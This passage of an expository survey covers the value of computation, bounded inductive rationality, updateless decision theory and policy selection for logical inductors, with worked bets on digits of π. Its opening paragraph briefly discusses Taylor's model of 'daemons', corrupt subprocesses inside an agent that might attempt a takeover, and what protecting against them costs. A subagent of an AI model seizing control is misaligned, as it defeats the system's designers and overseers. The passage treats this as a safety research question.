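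The overhead could still grow with the agent's size. Taylor pictured an agent as a tree of goals and subgoals, with some opportunity for corruption at each level. Suppose each level adds 10% to the resources needed for everything below it, and the number of levels grows by one whenever the number of parts doubles. An agent with about a thousand parts has ten levels and needs 2.6 times the original resources. With a million parts the factor is 6.7, and with a billion it is 17. Taylor was unsure how realistic this model was, and a commenter on her post objected that many powerful systems seem to work without daemons at all, since the human visual system never appears to attempt a takeover. According to another comment, even an overhead that grew with the agent's complexity would probably be tolerable for now. But it would make it impossible to prove that a protected agent can match an unprotected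 one to within a fixed factor at every size.

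## Choosing what to compute and acting without the rest

A reasoner with limited time has to decide which computations to run, including which subroutines to spend time on. A logical inductor makes no such decision. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". Someone who is curious about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it toward sentences that might prove or refute the conjecture. They suggest, in what they describe as pure speculation, that a separate algorithm could direct the search and use a partly trained inductor to identify facts that are likely to be related. This algorithm might sometimes choose to train the inductor further.

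### What a computation is worth

In 1952, Good pointed out that less good methods may "sometimes be preferred" when better ones take more work. Halpern and Pass (2011) quote this remark in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* as an early attempt to include the effort of computation in a theory of rational choice. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* recounts that in 1971 Good distinguished perfect or "type I" rationality, which ignores this effort, from "type II" rationality, which takes it into account.

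Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea for computer programs in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treat a computation as an action that takes time and is useful only because it may lead to a better choice. Its value is the expected utility of the choice the reasoner would make afterwards, minus the expected utility of the choice it would make now, minus the utility lost to the time the computation takes.

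Suppose a bet pays $10 if a remote digit of π is even and costs $8 if it is odd. The reasoner gives each possibility a probability of one half. Leaving out the cost of computing, its options are:

| What the reasoner does | Digit even | Digit odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accepts without computing | +$10 | −$8 | +$1 |
| Computes, then accepts only if the digit is even | +$10 | $0 | +$5 |

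The computation is worth at most $4, because half the time it saves the reasoner from losing $8. The reasoner should compute the digit if machine time costs $3, but accept the bet without computing if it costs $5. If an odd digit paid $1 instead of costing $8, the reasoner would accept the bet whatever the digit was, so computing it would be worth nothing.

Partial computations are harder to value. Nobody knows a quick test that predicts remote digits of π, but suppose one were right 55% of the time. If it indicated "odd", the digit would still have a 45% chance of being even, and the bet would still be worth 10 cents on average. The reasoner would accept the bet whatever the test indicated, so the test is worth nothing. But if two such independent tests both indicated "odd", the bet would lose 78 cents on average and the reasoner would decline it. Both tests would indicate "odd" about a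 quarter of the time, so together they are worth about 20 cents.

Russell and Wefald's simplest method values each step of computation as if the reasoner would act immediately after it. In this example, the method would give the first test no value, so the reasoner would never reach the second.

### Decisions in which thinking has a price

In Halpern and Pass's general framework, a decision maker chooses a program to make the decision. The payoff depends on the program's output and its *complexity*, which can represent its running time, its memory use or how hard the program is to find.

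Halpern and Pass's main example is a person without a computer who has to say whether a number n is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. As in Savage's bet, standard theory requires the person to work out the answer, however much work that takes. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass unless the answer is obvious.

Whether passing is sensible depends on how the number was chosen. Only about 3.7% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so answering "not prime" for a random one without calculating earns about $925 on average. Learning a fast, reliable method would add only $75. But if whoever sets the question picks primes and composites equally often, guessing earns nothing on average, passing is the best option without computing, and the method is worth $999. Halpern and Pass make the same comparison with smaller payoffs.

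The framework has to include impossible states, in which a composite number counts as prime, so that the decision maker can be uncertain whether n is prime. It also matters whether the decision maker chooses the program before or after seeing n, because afterwards some one-line program gives the right answer with almost no computation.

The framework can also value information that makes a computation easier. In another example, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret worth $1 million. The decision maker has time to try 2^20 combinations, which gives a chance of about one in a million and an expected gain of 95 cents. Learning the first 20 digits leaves only 2^20 combinations, so the decision maker is certain to open the safe. The 20 digits are worth almost $1 million, although they reveal nothing about the secret and have no value under the usual definition of information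 value.

Halpern and Pass also state a theorem about *zero-knowledge proofs*, which are interactive proofs from which the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The verifier could have produced everything it sees in the conversation by itself with some extra computation. Halpern and Pass show that, to someone who already knows the claim is true, the conversation is worth no more than a suitably faster computer. The theorem assumes that this person knows what every program outputs and how long it takes, so it doesn't cover the kind of uncertainty in the primality example.

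In *Algorithmic Rationality*, a related paper on games, Halpern and Pass (2014) show that when computation reduces players' payoffs, a game may have no *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose that randomising reduces a player's payoff more than always playing one move does. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the reduction and better after it, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one would do better with a different move, so no equilibrium remains. Halpern and Pass also prove that a computable game has an equilibrium if randomising does not reduce payoffs, each player has finitely many possible pieces of private information, and the players choose from a finite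 set of deterministic programs and random mixtures of them.

### Estimating the value also takes time

Deciding whether a computation is worthwhile itself takes computation, so a reasoner might first have to decide whether that computation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass avoid this regress by not counting the computation used to make these decisions. In both papers they assume that the decision maker already has probabilities for how long each program will run and whether its answer will be right, perhaps from experience.

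They concede that these probabilities take effort to compute. They think it would be fairly easy to penalize that effort, but then it would be unclear what someone who doesn't yet have the probabilities should do. They were exploring an approach in which the decision maker starts with a few well-understood programs, one of which is to think more. Thinking might produce new programs or better estimates, and the decision maker could stop at any time and use the best program found so far.

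*Bounded optimality*, the subject of *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoids the regress differently. A bounded-optimal agent runs whichever program, of all those its machine can run, would do best overall in the situations it is likely to face. That program might use a crude rule, such as computing a digit only when the possible loss is at least three times the cost of the machine time, without having to justify the rule each time. However, this shifts the difficulty to the agent's designer, who has to find the program.

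The regress does little harm in simple cases. We can show with a few multiplications that computing the digit in our bet is worth at most $4, which also limits how much effort a better estimate could be worth.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises a different objection, that Halpern and Pass use ordinary probabilities for the results of unfinished computations. Estimates that change as a person thinks, which Good called "dynamic probabilities", can't obey the standard axioms of probability. The objection doesn't affect the digit bet, which depends only on whether one digit is even or odd. It matters more when a decision depends on many facts whose logical connections the reasoner hasn't worked out. Logical inductors are designed to handle such connections, but *ARCHES* points out that their theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation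 a task will need, which a reasoner would need to decide whether to start.

### Learning which methods keep their promises

A reasoner that faces many similar decisions could also learn from experience when computing is worth the time. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) set a standard for what an agent should learn over an endless series of decisions. They deny that any theory could determine the best way to spend, for instance, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

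Oesterheld and colleagues begin with a choice between receiving 0.6 for certain and receiving the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6 without computing the digit, and they want a theory that explains why.

In each round, their agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a set of *hypotheses*, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

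1. *It does not overestimate.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
2. *It rejects hypotheses only for good reason.* The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations. The running total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit, as measured in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

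Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a new remote binary digit of π and a known amount x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises a reward of x. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, it earns 0.5 on average, and after a million tests its total would be about 10,000 more than it promised. So the agent's estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49, and similar hypotheses raise this lower bound arbitrarily close to 0.5.

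Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it has to earn these amounts. It can do so only by almost always choosing the digit when x is below 0.5 and choosing x when x is above 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to our bet, once we rescale its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent gets an endless series of such bets and can pay $3 each round to rent a machine that computes the digit. Renting earns $2 a round on average, which is more than the $1.90 promised by a hypothesis that recommends renting. The agent must therefore eventually average at least $1.90, which it can't do by accepting every bet without computing. It learns that computing is worthwhile without first estimating the value of the computation.

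Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with bounded computing power can meet their standard. If an option guarantees some amount in every round, such agents learn to earn at least that much. They also learn to earn at least the average payoff of an option whose payoffs are random or look random to them. Two of these agents playing against each other can settle into any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they can settle into either lasting cooperation or lasting defection.

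All these results concern the long run, as in logical induction, so they don't guarantee that the agent will treat the first remote digit it meets as a fair gamble. The agent also tries to maximize only the current round's reward and ignores how its choice might affect later rounds.

### Learning a fact too early

In the examples so far, learning a fact at worst took too much computation. But knowing a fact can also be a disadvantage when somebody else is predicting what the reasoner will do. Scott Garrabrant (2017) describes such a case as the second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

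An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know b but can tell what the agent would do in either case. If b is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, say $100, provided that the predictor expects it to take only $5 when b is 0.

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
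| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The second policy is far better, but an agent that already knows b won't follow it. If b is 0, there is no reward to win, so the agent takes the $10. If b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. The agent can't change that by taking less now, so it still takes the $10. Before learning b, the agent would have paid to commit itself to the second policy.

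In Garrabrant's formal version, the agent and the predictor are both logical inductors. The predictor is stronger, but its deductive process releases each bit much later than the agent's does. He argues that such situations are common. For example, a person who refuses to answer questions only when they have a secret reveals that they have one, so it may be worth refusing at other times too, even if it is awkward. Similarly, poker players have to play some weak hands as if they were strong.

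*Updateless decision theory* solves the problem for an agent that follows ordinary probability theory. The agent chooses a policy using its *prior*, the probabilities it had before learning anything, and then follows that policy whatever it learns. It can do this because its current probabilities are the prior conditioned on what it has learned.

A logical inductor has no prior in this sense, because it doesn't get its later prices by conditioning its earlier ones. Its day-one prices don't specify what it should believe after each possible discovery, and most of them are arbitrary because hardly any traders are active yet. Garrabrant mentions an attempt to supply a real prior, the *universal inductor*, but reports that it does not work for this purpose.

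### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes using an intermediate stage of the inductor in place of a prior. To make a decision on day n, the agent:

1. runs the inductor to a much earlier day, f(n);
2. uses that day's prices to estimate the expected payoff of each policy on a list, where a policy is a program that takes the prices on day n and returns an action;
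3. chooses the policy with the highest estimate, runs the inductor on to day n, and does what the policy recommends.

In Garrabrant's game, suppose day f(n) comes before the agent learns b. The early prices then give b even odds of being 0, and the second policy has the higher estimate. On day n the agent learns b and takes $5 if b is 0. Most of the computation can still happen at the later stage, because a policy may refer to any of that stage's prices.

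The drawback is that the agent chooses its policy using poor early beliefs. If f(n) is log₂ n, the prices on day 20 determine the policy for day one million. A later f(n) would give more sensible prices, but by then the agent might already have learned the fact it needed to ignore. Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f.

A comment on the post suggests adding a stage in which an even earlier day chooses how to use day f(n). A reply points out that the trade-off remains, because adding stages gives more protection against learning a fact too soon but makes decisions at the earliest stage worse. According to the reply, no general solution exists, because knowing which facts to ignore takes either a lot of thought or a lucky prior.

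Demski also thinks that policy selection fails in a problem called *Troll Bridge*. An agent occasionally tries a random action to see what happens, and a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments. Crossing deliberately is safe. But according to a proof sketch in the post, the agent can eventually prove that it should expect an explosion whenever it crosses, after which it crosses only when experimenting. Choosing a slower-growing f only delays this. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

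### Paying for an impossible digit

Demski also applied policy selection to a problem now known as *counterlogical mugging*. Omega, a reliable predictor, tells an agent that it made a plan before knowing whether the trillionth digit of π was even or odd. If the digit was even, Omega would ask the agent for $10. If it was odd, Omega would pay the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 had the digit been even. The digit turns out to be even, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

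An agent that hasn't computed the digit values a policy of paying at half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. Under policy selection, it therefore pays if the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). But paying seems foolish if Omega makes the same offer about the third digit of π, which almost everyone knows is 4. A slower-growing f makes the agent also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but Demski notes that the agent must then take crazier possibilities seriously too.

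The difficulty of the digit matters, although one response holds that the only question is whether Omega really hadn't computed it and really would have paid. Trusting Omega on both points is necessary but not enough to justify paying, because an agent that has always known the third digit has never been in a position where the offer looked attractive.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises a deeper objection. If the digit is really odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do in the mathematically impossible case where it is even. An advanced inductor knows the true digit and might realise that it is inside Omega's imagined case. It could then pay there, where paying is free, and still refuse whenever the digit really is even.

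To prevent this, Omega could also imagine the agent's own calculation of the digit giving a different result. But an inductor's traders calculate digits of π in countless ways, some encrypted and some not yet known to anyone, and Omega would have to change all of them consistently. Suppose Omega's changes miss the calculations of one inductor but affect those of another. The first still believes that the digit is odd, so it recognises the imagined case and pays. The second believes that the digit is even and refuses. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, because Omega rewards only the first inductor and does so because of how the two calculate.

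Garrabrant and colleagues leave open a similar question about reasoning from false sentences. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. The theorem was proved in 1994, and in standard logic anything follows from its being false. They hope that an inductor's prices conditional on a false sentence are reasonable while its disproof is still far off, but they have not proved this.

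*Doubts about Updatelessness* also argues that an agent should learn anything that would be the same in the case Omega imagines. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a bit is 1, but only if the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent can first see a clue that matches the bit 75% of the time. Always paying earns 50 cents on average. Paying only when the clue is 1 earns 62.5 cents, because the deal loses money on average when the clue is 0. But if the clue would have been different in the case Omega imagines, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

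### A time budget for each question

Policy selection requires the early stage to have beliefs about situations that arise much later. There are exponentially many such situations, but on any given day an inductor has sensible prices for only a limited number of sentences. One suggestion is to keep the early stage available as an algorithm that answers questions on demand and spends time on each question in proportion to the question's length.

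Suppose the budget is one second per digit of the number in the question. The early stage would get 13 seconds for the trillionth digit of π and 16 seconds for the quadrillionth, although the second takes at least a thousand times as long to compute. The early stage would treat both as coin tosses, so the agent would pay Omega in either case. If Omega asked whether 206,892,346 was even, the early stage would compute the answer immediately and the agent would refuse.

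This gives a clearer dividing line than an arbitrary choice of f, but the line depends on how Omega phrases the question. Omega could describe the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" and so on, with a billion ones. At one a second, this would take more than thirty years. The early stage would then have enough time to compute the digit, and the agent would keep its money.

An ordinary logical inductor can't price one sentence without pricing them all, because traders may base an order for one sentence on the price of any other. A possible remedy is to group sentences by length. Traders start with the shortest sentences and carry their remaining money to longer ones. When they trade on sentences of a given length, they may use only the prices of sentences of that length or shorter, from the same day or earlier. Each price then depends on only finitely many others.

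The restriction also weakens the market. Traders can no longer correct the price of a short sentence by comparing it with the prices of much longer ones, as some arguments about an agent's expected payoffs require. A trader that corrects prices on very high floors may also have to wait so long to get its money back that it can trade only on widely separated days. The early stage's answers to sufficiently long questions would therefore remain unreliable, and the agent would have to ask a later stage instead.
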